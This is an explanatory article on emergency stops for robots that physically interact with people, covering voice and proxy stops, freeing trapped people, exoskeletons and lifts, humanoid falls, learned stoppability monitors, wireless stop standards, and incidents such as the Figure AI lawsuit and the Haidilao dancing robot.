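To show with 95% confidence that a recogniser catches at least 99 out of 100 spoken stops, testers would need about 300 trials in a row without a miss. They would need more than 80,000 to show that speech was as dependable as the tested button.

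Speech compares better with a button that is poorly maintained. If the button is tested only once a year, the average chance that it won't work rises to about 1 in 76, slightly worse than the recogniser. But the button's contacts wear out regardless of whether there is an emergency, whereas speech recognition is most likely to fail during one, when the person may be choking, shouting in an unfamiliar voice or holding a spoon between their teeth. Recognition rates for calm speech in a quiet room are therefore a poor guide. A maker would need the miss rate for that person's voice, at that table, with the television on and food in their mouth.

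Making a speech recogniser more sensitive helps it catch more real stop commands, but it also triggers more false stops from the television. Henry Evans cannot speak, so he could not use a voice command however good the recogniser was. Voice is a useful extra way to pause a robot, but it should not be the only stop a person has.

### When medical staff hold the stop

A surgical patient is usually unconscious, so someone else has to be able to stop the robot. The surgeon may be working at a console a few metres away, watching a camera image, and an assistant at the operating table may be the only person who can see a robot arm pressing on the patient's leg. The assistant therefore needs a stop within reach, even if there is one at the console.

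IEC 80601-2-77 sets safety requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment. IEC 80601-2-78 does the same for medical robots that physically interact with an impaired patient for rehabilitation, assessment, compensation or alleviation. Both date from 2019 and build on IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, which still applies except where they change it.

IEC 60601-1 does not require an emergency stop on every machine. Where a maker relies on one, it must be readily accessible to the operator, work with a single action and be separate from the normal controls. The maker must also be able to count on the operator to be close enough and respond fast enough to prevent the harm, which would rule out relying on a nurse at the far end of the room.

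A rehabilitation patient strapped into a walking trainer is usually awake and should have a stop within reach, as should the wearer of an exoskeleton. The therapist also needs one, because the patient may faint or may have lost feeling in a leg.

The same standard may suit the feeding arm better than ISO 13482 when the arm makes up for movement that the user has lost. That could help him, because IEC 60601-1 defines the operator as the person handling the equipment, and a patient can be an operator. If the man at dinner directs the robot himself, a stop that is accessible to the operator has to be accessible to him.

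### A proxy or a veto

An unconscious person or a baby needs a proxy, meaning somebody who stops the robot on their behalf. A proxy can also notice things the person being touched cannot, such as a robot arm moving behind their head. It may be better to give that person no stop at all if they would keep pressing it by accident, or if they do not understand that stopping the robot may leave them half out of bed.

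But a proxy has to be watching to know when to stop the robot. During the home trial, the man's caregiver did the laundry while he ate, which he had hoped the robot would make possible. Another time she sat with him and helped, but watched the film while he chewed. An occupational therapist lowered his rated need for help at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", with the caregiver on standby. People will pay less attention to the robot as it becomes more useful, yet watching the fork with her thumb on a switch would occupy the caregiver about as much as feeding him herself.

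A proxy also cannot feel what the robot is doing. By the time the proxy sees the person wince, the food may already have burnt their mouth. These seem sufficient reasons to let anybody who can give a reliable signal stop the robot themselves, alongside anyone else who can stop it.

A person can also signal a robot to stop without using a device. The robot that Gordon and colleagues describe pauses on its way to the mouth if the person is talking or has their mouth closed. Babies refuse a spoon by closing their mouths, and the same signal would work for many people with dementia who could not use a button. But the camera has to detect the signal correctly. In one phase of the *WAFFLE* (2025) study, people opened their mouths early, expecting the robot to finish its approach, and this made it stop. The system let users choose how assertive the robot should be. Of the two people who later tried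 it at home, one used the least assertive setting and the other used the most assertive.

False stops are the main cost of a veto that responds to faint signals. A simple rule from decision theory shows how much of that cost is worth bearing. Let p be the chance that a signal is a genuine attempt to stop, F the cost of stopping for nothing and M the cost of missing a real stop. The robot should stop whenever

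p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real stop request is 100 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the robot should stop when there is at least about a 1% chance that the person wants it to stop. Gordon and colleagues make a similar choice with muscle spasms, preferring false detections to missed ones.

Such a sensitive robot will stop often. One participant in the campus study ate 30 bites in a meal. If 5% of the approaches ended in a false stop, he would average 1.5 false stops per meal and have about an 80% chance of at least one. Whether he puts up with that depends on how the robot is restarted. If he can restart it with a click, each false stop takes him a few seconds. If his caregiver has to come back from the laundry to reset it, F might be ten times as large, which would raise the threshold to about 9%, and he may well ask her to turn the sensitivity down.

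## When stopping traps, drops or falls on the person

Pressing stop is supposed to leave a robot in a safe state. An arm bolted to a factory floor is usually safe once it stops moving, but a robot that is touching someone may not be. A stopped arm can keep a hand trapped, a lift or exoskeleton can drop the person in it, and a humanoid can fall on someone beside it.

### Freeing a trapped person

A chess robot in Moscow broke a boy's finger in 2022. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the news agency TASS that the boy had hurried his move and left the robot no time to respond, which may explain why the gripper closed on him. It stayed closed until adults freed him. An emergency stop might not have helped, because many grippers are built to keep their hold when the power goes off.

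Grippers are built to hold on when the power fails because one that let go could drop a car part on somebody's foot. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) quotes ISO guidance under which a loss of power to a gripper should not lead to "loss of load, unexpected motion, or other hazards". But unless a gripper has a sensor that can distinguish a finger from a chess piece, it will also keep hold of a finger when the power fails.

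Somebody then has to free the person, and there are several ways to do it.

**Releasing the brakes.** A brake release sends electricity to the brake but not to the motor, so the joint can turn freely. Gravity can then move the arm. Suppose the part of an arm beyond the shoulder weighs 10 kg and its centre of mass is 0.4 metres out. It turns the shoulder with

10 × 9.81 × 0.4 ≈ 39 newton-metres

If the arm is lying across somebody's chest 0.8 metres from the shoulder, it presses down with 39/0.8, or about 49 newtons, as soon as the brake opens. A helper should therefore take the arm's weight before pressing the release. Sometimes it is better to free a joint that swings the arm sideways instead.

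**Back-driving.** This means pushing the arm by hand so that the joint turns the motor instead of the other way round. The gears multiply the motor's friction. If the gear ratio is N, the friction at the motor is τ and the helper pushes at a distance r from the joint, the force needed is roughly

F = N × τ / r

If a robot arm's joint has a gear ratio of 100 and friction of 0.05 newton-metres, a helper pushing half a metre from the joint needs only 10 newtons to move the arm once the brake is open. A gripper finger with the same motor and gears, pushed 5 cm from its pivot, needs 100 newtons. Some screw-driven grippers won't open by hand at all. Adults who can easily shove the arm aside may be unable to open its fingers, so a gripper that works near people should have its own release.

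**Automatic retreat.** The robot can also back away by itself. In the collision tests described earlier, this ended contact that a simple stop would have prolonged. In the spring model of the hand used earlier, a retreat of 2 mm reduces the force by 150 newtons, and a few centimetres would let the person pull the hand out. The path the arm has just travelled is usually the best way back, since it was clear a moment ago. If the gripper is holding a sleeve or finger, it must open first, or the retreat will pull the person along.

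A robot's retreat matters most to people who cannot back away themselves. The dancer in the *Somatic Safety* incident had taken off their prostheses and was leaning back on cushions when the robot arm came close. According to *Somatic Safety*, the protective cushions may have made it harder for the dancer to escape.

ISO's industrial robot standard has a clause on moving the robot without drive power and another on what the instruction handbook must explain about it. The handbook must also cover abnormal and emergency situations. The 2011 edition required that people be able to move the axes without drive power in an emergency, single-handedly where practicable, and that the instructions warn about gravity when the brakes are released. These rules are sensible for a factory, where the employer can train people to use the release. The chess robot was outside the standard because it was playing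 children in front of an audience.

Even in a factory, the trapped person can rarely reach the release, which may be on the controller or the base of the arm. The workers who tried to free the die-cast operator in 1984 had to fetch a second pendant before they could move the robot. A care robot in a private home may have only one other person nearby, or nobody. I expect a short automatic retreat would help more there than a release lever, provided the robot retreats while its motors still have power. After an emergency stop has cut the power, only a spring, a weight or a person can move the arm.

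### Robots that hold a person up

Cutting the power can drop a person whose weight the robot is carrying. A man with paralysed legs who is standing in a powered exoskeleton depends on its motors to keep his knees straight, so his legs will give way if the motors go limp.

When the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first such exoskeleton in 2014, it listed "device stoppage" as a risk, along with falls and premature battery failure, even though stopping counts as the remedy on a factory robot.

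Designers can lock the joints instead. When power fails, some exoskeletons lock the knees and leave the hips free, much like an ordinary leg brace. This works well if the wearer is standing on both feet with crutches. If power fails in the middle of a step, one knee may lock while bent, and the wearer can still fall with a rigid frame strapped on. The wearer also can't sit down until someone unlocks the knees.

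Damping lets the joints give way slowly. An electric motor works as a generator when something else turns it, and connecting its terminals together makes it resist the turning. The resistance grows with speed:

τ = b × ω

Here τ is the resisting torque, ω is the speed of the joint and b depends on the motor and gears. Under a steady load, the joint speeds up until the resistance matches the load, then keeps turning at that speed. The damping can't hold the joint still, because there is no resistance at zero speed. Its advantage is that it can work with a flat battery.

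A lift shows how much difference it makes. Take a person of 70 kg hanging half a metre above a bed. If the lift simply lets go, they land at

√(2 × 9.81 × 0.5) ≈ 3.1 metres per second

If damping holds the descent to 0.1 metres per second, they take five seconds to come down. In that time the motor has to turn about 343 joules into heat. That is roughly 69 watts, no more than an old light bulb used.

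Slow lowering helps only if there is something suitable underneath. If the robot stops halfway between a bed and a wheelchair, lowering puts the person on the floor. A lifting robot should therefore keep holding the person when somebody presses stop and have a separate control for lowering, as many patient hoists do. It should hold them only temporarily, because a sling can press on the thighs or make breathing difficult, and it needs a way to lower them that works without mains power.

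A gait trainer uses robotic legs to move a patient's legs on a treadmill while a hoist and overhead harness take some of the patient's weight. In an emergency stop, the treadmill belt has to stop with the robotic legs, or it will drag the patient's feet backwards. In ISO 13850's terms, the emergency stop's span of control should include both. The hoist has to keep holding the patient, and letting it go slack would be a serious mistake. The therapist then has to lower the patient and undo the cuffs.

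Doctors have reported leg fractures in people using powered exoskeletons after a spinal cord injury. Bones that have carried little weight for years break more easily, and the person may not feel the break. These cases are a reason for caution about sudden locking, but they can't give an injury rate without a count of the sessions in which no one was hurt. A badly aligned joint can also cause a fracture without any stop.

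### Why a humanoid falls when its power goes off

The wearer of an exoskeleton with locked knees at least has crutches for support. A humanoid has to balance by itself with constant small corrections, and it falls soon after they stop. Braking every joint doesn't solve this. Prather and Keller, in a study from a group convened by the engineering association IEEE, point out that a locked pose is generally unstable, so a humanoid with its brakes on and its power off is not necessarily in a safe state.

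They put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and warn that one could trap a toddler, a pet or an old person beneath it. A rough calculation shows what the fall would be like. Treat the robot as a rigid, uniform rod of length L, tipping about its feet from a small lean θ₀. While the lean is small, it grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t × √(3g/2L))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 2 degrees, the rod takes about one second to reach 20 degrees, and only another half-second to hit the floor. The top of it lands at √(3gL), or nearly 7 metres per second. The energy is about 530 joules, seven times that of the 150 kg household robot from ISO's guide moving at full speed.

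A real humanoid would probably crumple somewhat, which could soften the fall or change its direction. A person standing next to it would still have very little time to move away after noticing it lean, and a person it was helping out of bed would have none.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fail-passive gap" between machinery standards and humanoids. The standards generally assume that a machine is safe once its power is off and stays safe without further action. A humanoid's safe state is standing in balance, which requires its sensors, software and motors to keep working.

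It is hard to show that a humanoid robot's emergency stop is reliable. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, cite a conventional emergency stop in which two monitored switches cut the power. The switches have an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one in 79,000 years. A humanoid would fall if such switches cut its power, so its balance controller takes their place, and there is no comparable figure for that controller.

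### Standing, kneeling or sinking to the floor

A humanoid can respond to a stop command in several ways.

| Response | What the robot does | Motor power afterwards | Risk to a person in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | Its joints go limp or lock, and it falls | Off | It may land on them at full weight |
| Damping | Its joints resist while it sinks | On or off, depending on the design | It falls more gently, but may still trap them |
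| Kneeling or sitting | It lowers itself and then switches off | Off | A knee or hip may come down on them |
| Planned standing stop | It finishes or adds a step and stands still | On | It may step on them, or fall later if balance fails |

Damping works best when the robot folds at the knees and hips. It does much less when the whole body tips over the edge of a foot, because no motor turns at that edge. The drive maker Synapticon says its motor drives can provide damping for up to 30 joints, and its *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes the result as guided falling. Damping in the drives may still work when the main computer does not.

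Having the robot kneel or sit before switching off would fit the existing rules best, because an emergency stop has to end with the power off. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's standing halt to category 1, but say the classification depends on whether the power ever goes off. If the motors keep the robot balanced indefinitely, the halt looks more like category 2 and would not qualify as an emergency stop. However, kneeling or sitting would take several seconds and require a clear patch of floor, and anyone in the robot's arms would have to go down with it.

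*Emergent stop for humanoid robots* (Tanaka, Takubo and colleagues, 2006) describes a method for stopping a walking robot while keeping it standing. After a stop command, the method changes the robot's gait in real time by controlling the zero moment point, roughly the point on the ground through which the robot's weight and momentum act. This point has to stay within the area that the feet cover or enclose. How far the method shifts it depends on when in the step the command arrives.

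The timing matters because a walking robot may have to take another step before it can stand still. A simple model gives the place where it must put its foot, the capture point, as a distance ahead of its centre of mass:

d = v × √(h/g)

Here v is the walking speed and h is the height of the centre of mass. With h at 0.9 metres, a robot walking at 0.25 metres per second has a capture point about 8 cm ahead, which may already be under its foot. At 1 metre per second the point is 30 cm ahead, so the robot must step forward to stop. If the person who pressed the button is standing there, the robot needs another place to step.

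Ding and colleagues note that stopping too abruptly can itself upset a humanoid's balance and make it fall. Better brakes on a robot arm nearly always shorten the time a person is in danger, but a humanoid has a limit beyond which braking harder increases the danger, and that limit changes during each step.

### A test of the standing stop

Ding and colleagues tested a standing stop on a Unitree G1, a small humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. The robot picked up and put down one-inch cubes in a partly enclosed space of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. If somebody broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sent a wireless command to halt, which the robot's balance software had to carry out.

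The equipment outside the robot caused little of the delay. The light curtain took 11 milliseconds, the controller's input up to 10, its program up to 40 and the wireless message normally up to 39. The robot took up to 20 milliseconds more to receive the command, then between 0.3 and 1 second to come to a standstill. The slowest stop took about 1.1 seconds, or nearly 1.3 if the robot had to wait for the wireless link to time out.

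ISO 13855 uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the width of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them. Distance is a workable safeguard only where there is plenty of it, so it can't protect someone the robot is already touching.

The researchers cut the communication link in four ways, three times each. With nobody leaning on it, the G1 came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but 12 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. The results do not yet include how often the robot stops successfully when somebody breaks the light curtain or presses the button while it is walking or handling a cube.

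### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a standing stop works only from some positions, a robot could try to predict whether it will work from its current one. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to do this. For each position, the network estimates the probability that a fixed stopping routine will bring the robot to a stable standing pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint going past its range.

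To get training examples, the researchers recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor, carrying it away and putting it down. They copied moments from those recordings into a simulator and ran the stopping routine from each one. Failures are rare in ordinary walking, so they took more samples from the parts of the task where the network made mistakes.

Most failures in this task were collisions rather than falls. The legs usually stayed still, and the upper body hit something as the arms moved to their stopping pose. A stop that moves the arms could knock somebody standing close, or tighten a hold on somebody between them, even if the robot keeps its balance.

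On five new recordings from the real robot, the network correctly identified 94.1% of the positions from which stopping would fail and 70.0% of those from which it would succeed. The correct labels came from the simulator, so these figures measure agreement with the simulator, not with the outcomes of real stops. If stopping would fail from about 35% of positions, as in the training data, more than a third of the network's warnings would be false.

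The designer can make the network more or less cautious. In simulation, one setting caught 99.4% of the bad positions but recognised only 62% of the good ones, while another caught 81.5% and recognised 98.9%. When the floor had higher friction, the share of bad positions the network caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot's feet gripped and it tripped in ways that had not occurred in training. A rubber bath mat might have the same effect.

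Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, a reliability grade roughly equivalent to performance level d. This seems wrong, because level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a robot needed the network once an hour and the network missed 1% of bad positions, it would make a dangerous miss every 100 hours on average. In a later paper, Ding and colleagues, who include three of the Siemens engineers from the first, take the more careful view that a monitor learned from data can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide the evidence for certification.

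### Safe-Stop and the choice to fall

The network from Sun and colleagues is specific to one task. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (September 2026) proposes a more general system called Safe-Stop. It has a learned stop policy, a program trained to halt the robot, and two estimators that predict whether the policy can succeed from the robot's current state. None of the three depends on what the robot was doing before the stop command, so they work on new tasks without retraining.

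One estimator learns from the results of many attempts by the stop policy to predict the probability that the next attempt will succeed. Its predictions can reflect abilities that the policy acquired in training and that nobody designed.

The other works from the robot's physical state, using a method from control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. In a standard version, l(x) is positive when state x is an acceptable place to finish, and g(x) is positive as long as the robot has not failed. If x′ is the state a moment later, then

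V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ l(x), V(x′) } }

V is positive only if the robot has not failed and either has finished or can still finish from the next state. Working backwards from successful finishes shows which states still allow the robot to finish without failing.

Safe-Stop attempts the stop only if both estimators agree that it is feasible. Otherwise it switches to damping and lets the robot go down.

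Requiring both estimators to approve a state reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong rejections. Suppose each estimator wrongly approves 5% of the states from which stopping will fail, and their mistakes are independent. Both then approve only 0.25% of those states. But if each also wrongly rejects 5% of the states from which stopping would work, at least one rejects 9.75% of them, and the robot sinks to the floor when it could have remained standing. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since both estimators concern the same robot and stop policy, so both effects would be smaller in practice.

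A false alarm in Safe-Stop causes a fall, whereas in most safety systems it only wastes time. Falling slowly may be the right choice for a robot alone on a warehouse floor, because it does less damage than a failed attempt to stay upright. With a child at the robot's feet, an attempt with a 60% chance of success could be better than a certain fall. To choose well, the robot would have to detect where people are and predict what its fall would do to them, as well as whether it can stay upright.

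The goal of a controlled fall matters for the same reason. *SafeFall* (2025) presents a learned policy that takes over when a humanoid can no longer avoid falling. It uses a model of which parts of the robot are easily damaged, mainly to protect the robot. A humanoid might twist to one side to protect its head and hands, and land on someone standing there. For use around people, a designer would have to make the policy account for injuries to them and give these far more weight than a broken robot hand.

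### What one maker tells its users

Robots already on sale use simpler methods. The RBQ, a four-legged robot from the South Korean company Rainbow Robotics, has two emergency controls. According to the company's *Emergency Stop Procedures*, a push button on the robot's back puts every joint into high damping. The robot then resists being pushed, accepts no movement commands and may settle to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors.

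The company tells users that the robot may take up to about a metre to stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. Its legs do not lock when the power is off, so it may still slide, roll or fall on stairs, and the company advises people to approach it only from a safe direction. This advice does not help someone the robot is already touching.

Having two buttons is a problem because the user needs to know, in an emergency, which one makes the robot collapse more softly. That button may also be on the far side of the robot from someone standing in front of it.

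Under the recovery instructions, the user releases the button, makes the robot stand up again and then finds the cause. If the robot has come down on somebody's leg, standing it up may free them, or the robot may step on them. A person should look under the robot before commanding it to stand.

### ISO 25785-1 and the gap in the home

The existing standards were not written for such robots. In its proposal for a new standard, BSI explained that ISO's standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots and that neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fills the gap. Prather and Keller found one American standard for industrial mobile robots that does not exclude legged machines, but it covers only whether a heavy or outstretched load will tip the robot over.

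The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will apply to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage, and consultation was under way. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. On that schedule, the standard would be published around mid-2028.

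Novanta says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. This seems wise for stopping, since nobody yet knows whether sitting, standing or sinking is safest. It also means the standard will need good tests. Prather and Keller argue that hourly failure rates are a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall when no part has failed. They would rather measure how often a robot succeeds at a given manoeuvre under given conditions. No published standard had a test for this when they wrote in September 2025.

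ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover robots that people wear or ride, or robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A second part, on using the robots covered by the first in particular applications, is to follow.

For homes, ISO refers readers to ISO 13482. Prather and Keller report that under this standard makers are to minimise overturning and falling due to a failure or foreseeable misuse, and that it refers to stability tests for wheelchairs. Such tests can show how far a machine may lean before it tips, but not whether a walking robot will stay up after somebody presses stop.

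The revision of ISO 13482 may leave another gap, because ISO's 2024 draft contains no requirements for service robots that transport people. ISO 25785-1 would not cover a humanoid that carries someone from bed to a chair at home, because the robot is used at home. If the final ISO 13482 also omits carrying, there would be no product standard written for a robot that can fall over while holding a person in the home, unless the maker sold it as a medical robot, in which case the medical standards would apply.

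### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in California on 21 November 2025. His lawsuit includes claims about how Figure treated its emergency stop. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company dismissed him days after he raised concerns with its executives.

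Gruendel alleges that he urged Figure in writing to maintain a certified emergency stop system, according to a summary by the law firm DDG. He lost his job on 2 September 2025, and says the company gave a "change in direction" as the reason. The complaint also alleges that Figure dropped certification of the emergency stop and that employees stood near robots without reliable stop controls, according to Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Gruendel also claims that impact tests on one model produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

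Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and will contest his claims in court (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

These remain one side's allegations, and they are poor evidence of how Figure's robots behave. If the claim about certification is true, how much it matters depends on what the certificate would have covered. Certifying the button and its wiring is ordinary engineering, and Figure would have little excuse for abandoning it. But the analysis by Ding and colleagues suggests that certifying even a perfect button could not have shown that the robot would stay on its feet.

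### Should the robot choose how to stop?

A person pressing stop on a humanoid may not know that it is in the middle of a step, that its capture point (the spot where it must step to come to a stop) is under their own foot, or that it will collapse if it loses power now. The robot can measure most of this hundreds of times a second, which is a strong argument for letting it decide how to come to rest.

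A decision about how to stop can turn into a decision about whether to stop. Sun and colleagues see two uses for their network. It can trigger a stop by itself before the robot reaches a position from which stopping would fail, and it can discourage a stop that would come too early. Triggering a stop adds to people's protection, but discouraging one could leave somebody pressing a button while the robot keeps moving, perhaps because the network misclassified a good position as bad, as it did with 30% of good positions.

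The person also has information that the robot lacks. When a humanoid is helping a woman out of bed, she may feel its hold hurting her ribs even though its sensors register the hold as normal. The safest stop for her may be for the robot to loosen its arms and keep standing. If the robot judges only its own balance, it could stop without falling but keep squeezing her.

A separate "let go" signal would help her, although letting go is dangerous if she can't stand. The robot could lower her to the bed first, but she would have to wait in the grip that made her press the button. No setting can both release her at once and protect her from a fall.

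One reasonable compromise is to let the robot choose how it stops but not the time limit. Pressing the stop would end the task immediately, and the robot would have to be at rest within a period the maker had tested and told the user about. In the Siemens trials, that period would have been about 1.3 seconds. If the robot had not found a good way to stop by then, it would have to go into damping, even if it estimated that another second would have kept it on its feet.

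## Remote operators, wireless stops and several people in charge

A stop command works only if it reaches the robot. The signal from a button on the robot's body takes a short, simple route, but many home robots take commands by radio from a person who may be in the next room or in another city. The link can fail, and several people can be in charge of one robot without seeing each other.

### How a wireless stop works

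A wired stop button keeps a circuit closed until somebody presses it, so a cut cable stops the robot just as a press does. A wireless handset that transmitted only when someone pressed stop would lack this protection, because a flat battery and an untouched button would both result in no signal. Designers therefore make the handset repeat an "all is well" message many times a second. The robot stops if it receives a stop command or if the messages no longer arrive.

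The standard for these systems is IEC 62745, and its current edition is IEC (2017). The European version, CENELEC's *EN 62745* (2017), has clauses on stopping, reset, loss of power and the use of several handsets. A draft second edition, IEC (2025), went to a vote that closed in February 2026, so its details may still change.

The draft distinguishes an active stop, which occurs when the robot receives a stop command, from a passive stop, which occurs when it receives no valid message. A message is valid only if it carries that robot's address and passes an error check. Loss of range, a flat battery or radio interference can each cause a passive stop.

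When the link returns, the robot must not resume dangerous movement by itself. It must first receive a neutral message, which keeps the link alive without commanding anything dangerous. Then someone must act deliberately, for example by releasing a control and pressing it again. Otherwise the robot could lurch forward when someone walked back into range with a thumb on the joystick.

Corrupted messages worry engineers more than lost ones, because a lost message leads towards a stop while a corrupted one might pass for "carry on". The draft limits the hourly rate of undetected errors to 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the safety function:

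Λ = R × ν × b

Here R is the chance that an error in one message goes undetected, ν is the number of safety messages per hour and b is the number of receivers. Suppose one robot receives 20 messages a second, or 72,000 an hour, and its stop function is at the limit for performance level c, which is three dangerous failures per million hours. R must then be below about 4 in 10 trillion. The draft also sets level c as the minimum for the safety functions of a wireless system and requires that no single fault disable them.

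### How long the robot should wait

A robot that stopped after one missing message would stop very often, but if it waited several seconds, it would keep moving while nobody could stop it by radio. The draft's published preview gives no time limit, so this example uses illustrative numbers: the robot expects a message every 50 milliseconds, one message in 100 is lost at random, and the arm moves at 250 mm per second.

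| Messages missed in a row before stopping | Waiting time | Distance before braking starts | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 25 mm | About 7 an hour |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 37.5 mm | About one in 14 hours |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 50 mm | About one in 58 days of continuous use |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 125 mm | Practically none |

Real losses come in bursts, so four missed messages is a harder choice than it looks. If a person's body blocks the signal for 0.3 seconds once an hour, the first three settings each cause a false stop every hour, and only the last avoids it. A maker therefore has to measure the radio link in real homes before choosing a setting.

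If the link fails, the waiting time is the longest the robot can keep moving while the button does nothing. It does not delay a stop command that gets through. One compromise is to slow the arm after 0.2 seconds without a signal and stop it after 0.5 seconds. False stops are more serious on a humanoid that cuts its power when the handset's battery runs out, because the robot then falls over.

### A stop button that looks live

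All of this protects people only if the robot needs the handset's messages to keep moving. A robot that works by itself may keep moving when its handset is switched off, out of range or connected to a different robot. The handset's stop button then cannot stop that robot, but it looks the same as before. Someone who trusts the button may stand closer to the robot than they otherwise would, and will lose a second or two pressing it again before trying anything else.

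The draft requires a light or other sign on the handset while it is transmitting. This shows that the handset is sending, but not that the robot is receiving. The draft mentions a sign of reception only in a note, as something that can be useful. It should be required for any robot that touches people. The light on a stop button should come on only when the robot replies to the button's signal.

Users of the X2, a robot from the Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot, could easily connect the wrong controller. The X2 uses a PlayStation-style controller, and several may appear under the same name in the app, according to AgiBot's manual. The company advises users to try connecting several times until they learn the hardware address of their own. The controller switches itself off after it disconnects. In its precautions for using the controller, AgiBot warns that a low battery may prevent the user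 from changing the robot's mode and so make the robot fall, but it does not explain there what the robot does if the connection drops.

According to a note in the IEC draft, which cites IEC 60204-1, a wireless emergency stop must not be a machine's only one. A second button on the robot's body does not depend on batteries or pairing, but the person in the robot's arms may not be able to reach it.

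### Home robots with an operator somewhere else

An employee of 1X can remotely guide NEO, the company's home humanoid. The robot is about 1.68 metres tall and costs $20,000. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, describes it as soft, slow-moving and still in need of human help. 1X's *NEO Home Robot* promises early owners "basic autonomy" and says that an employee, called an Expert, can supervise tasks the robot has not learned.

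| Person | Means of control | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resident at home | Voice | Asking for chores and using other features |
| Owner, at home or away | Phone app | Scheduling chores, monitoring NEO and communicating remotely |
| Owner, away from home | Remote control | Piloting NEO |
| 1X Expert | Remote supervision at scheduled times | Guiding NEO through unfamiliar tasks |

Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit* adds that an owner can start a chore with "the click of a button" and book the Expert's visit. Every control in the table is for putting NEO to work or watching it, and none is a dedicated emergency stop. NEO may well have one that a list of selling points might not mention.

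The blog Boxmining, a weak source for safety claims, lists some plausible safeguards: operators cannot connect without the user's explicit approval, users can mark areas as off limits, and the system can blur people out of the operator's view. These are sensible protections against a stranger looking around the house, but two could hinder a rescue. An operator who sees only a blur may miss the wince that should make them stop. A resident who is lying under the robot and cannot reach the phone may be unable to approve the connection the operator needs to lift the robot off them.

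### If the connection drops while the robot is touching someone

Suppose an operator is guiding a home humanoid as it steadies a woman by the elbow, and the Wi-Fi fails. If the robot freezes, it may trap her, and if it goes limp, it may leave her without support. Carrying on by itself is also a poor option, because the operator was there to guide it through a task it had not been trained to do.

The best response is probably for the robot to slow down, keep supporting her for a moment, then loosen its hand and stand still. The robot has to store that routine on board, because nobody can send it once the link is lost. The maker also has to decide in advance how the robot will detect whether she is leaning on it.

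The operator may not notice the failure at once either, because frozen video of a robot looks much like live video of a robot standing still. Like the resident's button, the operator's screen needs to show clearly when the connection is lost.

Before letting such a robot touch anyone, a buyer should ask its maker where the emergency stop is, whether the stop works without the internet, what the robot does with its hands when the connection drops, and who can start the robot again. AgiBot at least answers the first question publicly and in detail, though its answer is not reassuring.

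### The dancing robot at Haidilao

In early 2026, staff at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, struggled to stop a dancing humanoid robot. *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, a report by the local television station KTVU, describes a two-minute video of the event. The robot got too close to some diners and its hands hit their table, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tried to pull it away but could not. Two more came to help, but it kept marching in place while all three held it. Staff eventually deactivated it, and it froze mid-move.

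Reports give different but compatible explanations of the cause. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) cites a Mercury News report that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned. According to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, the company told NBC that staff had moved the robot near the table at a guest's request. A robot can still need stopping when it is working normally but is in the wrong mode and the wrong place.

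The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* describes employees fumbling with a remote control while they held the robot. The American Bazaar, citing TechCrunch, reports that the robot was apparently an AgiBot X2 and suggests that the staff might not have known how to use its kill switch.

If the robot was an X2, that would be easy to understand. According to AgiBot's manual, the controller's emergency stop requires pressing L1, R1 and Create together. Pressing L2, R2 and Create puts the robot into damping instead. The phone app also has an emergency stop, but it asks for a second confirmation. The general rule is that an emergency stop should take a single human action. The three-button combination barely meets that rule, and only for someone who already knows it. The app's confirmation step violates the rule for everyone.

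AgiBot warns that after an emergency stop, the 35 kg robot loses force in every joint and collapses. The robot in the video froze instead, so the staff may have ended the dance some other way. However, three people were holding it up, which could have hidden a collapse.

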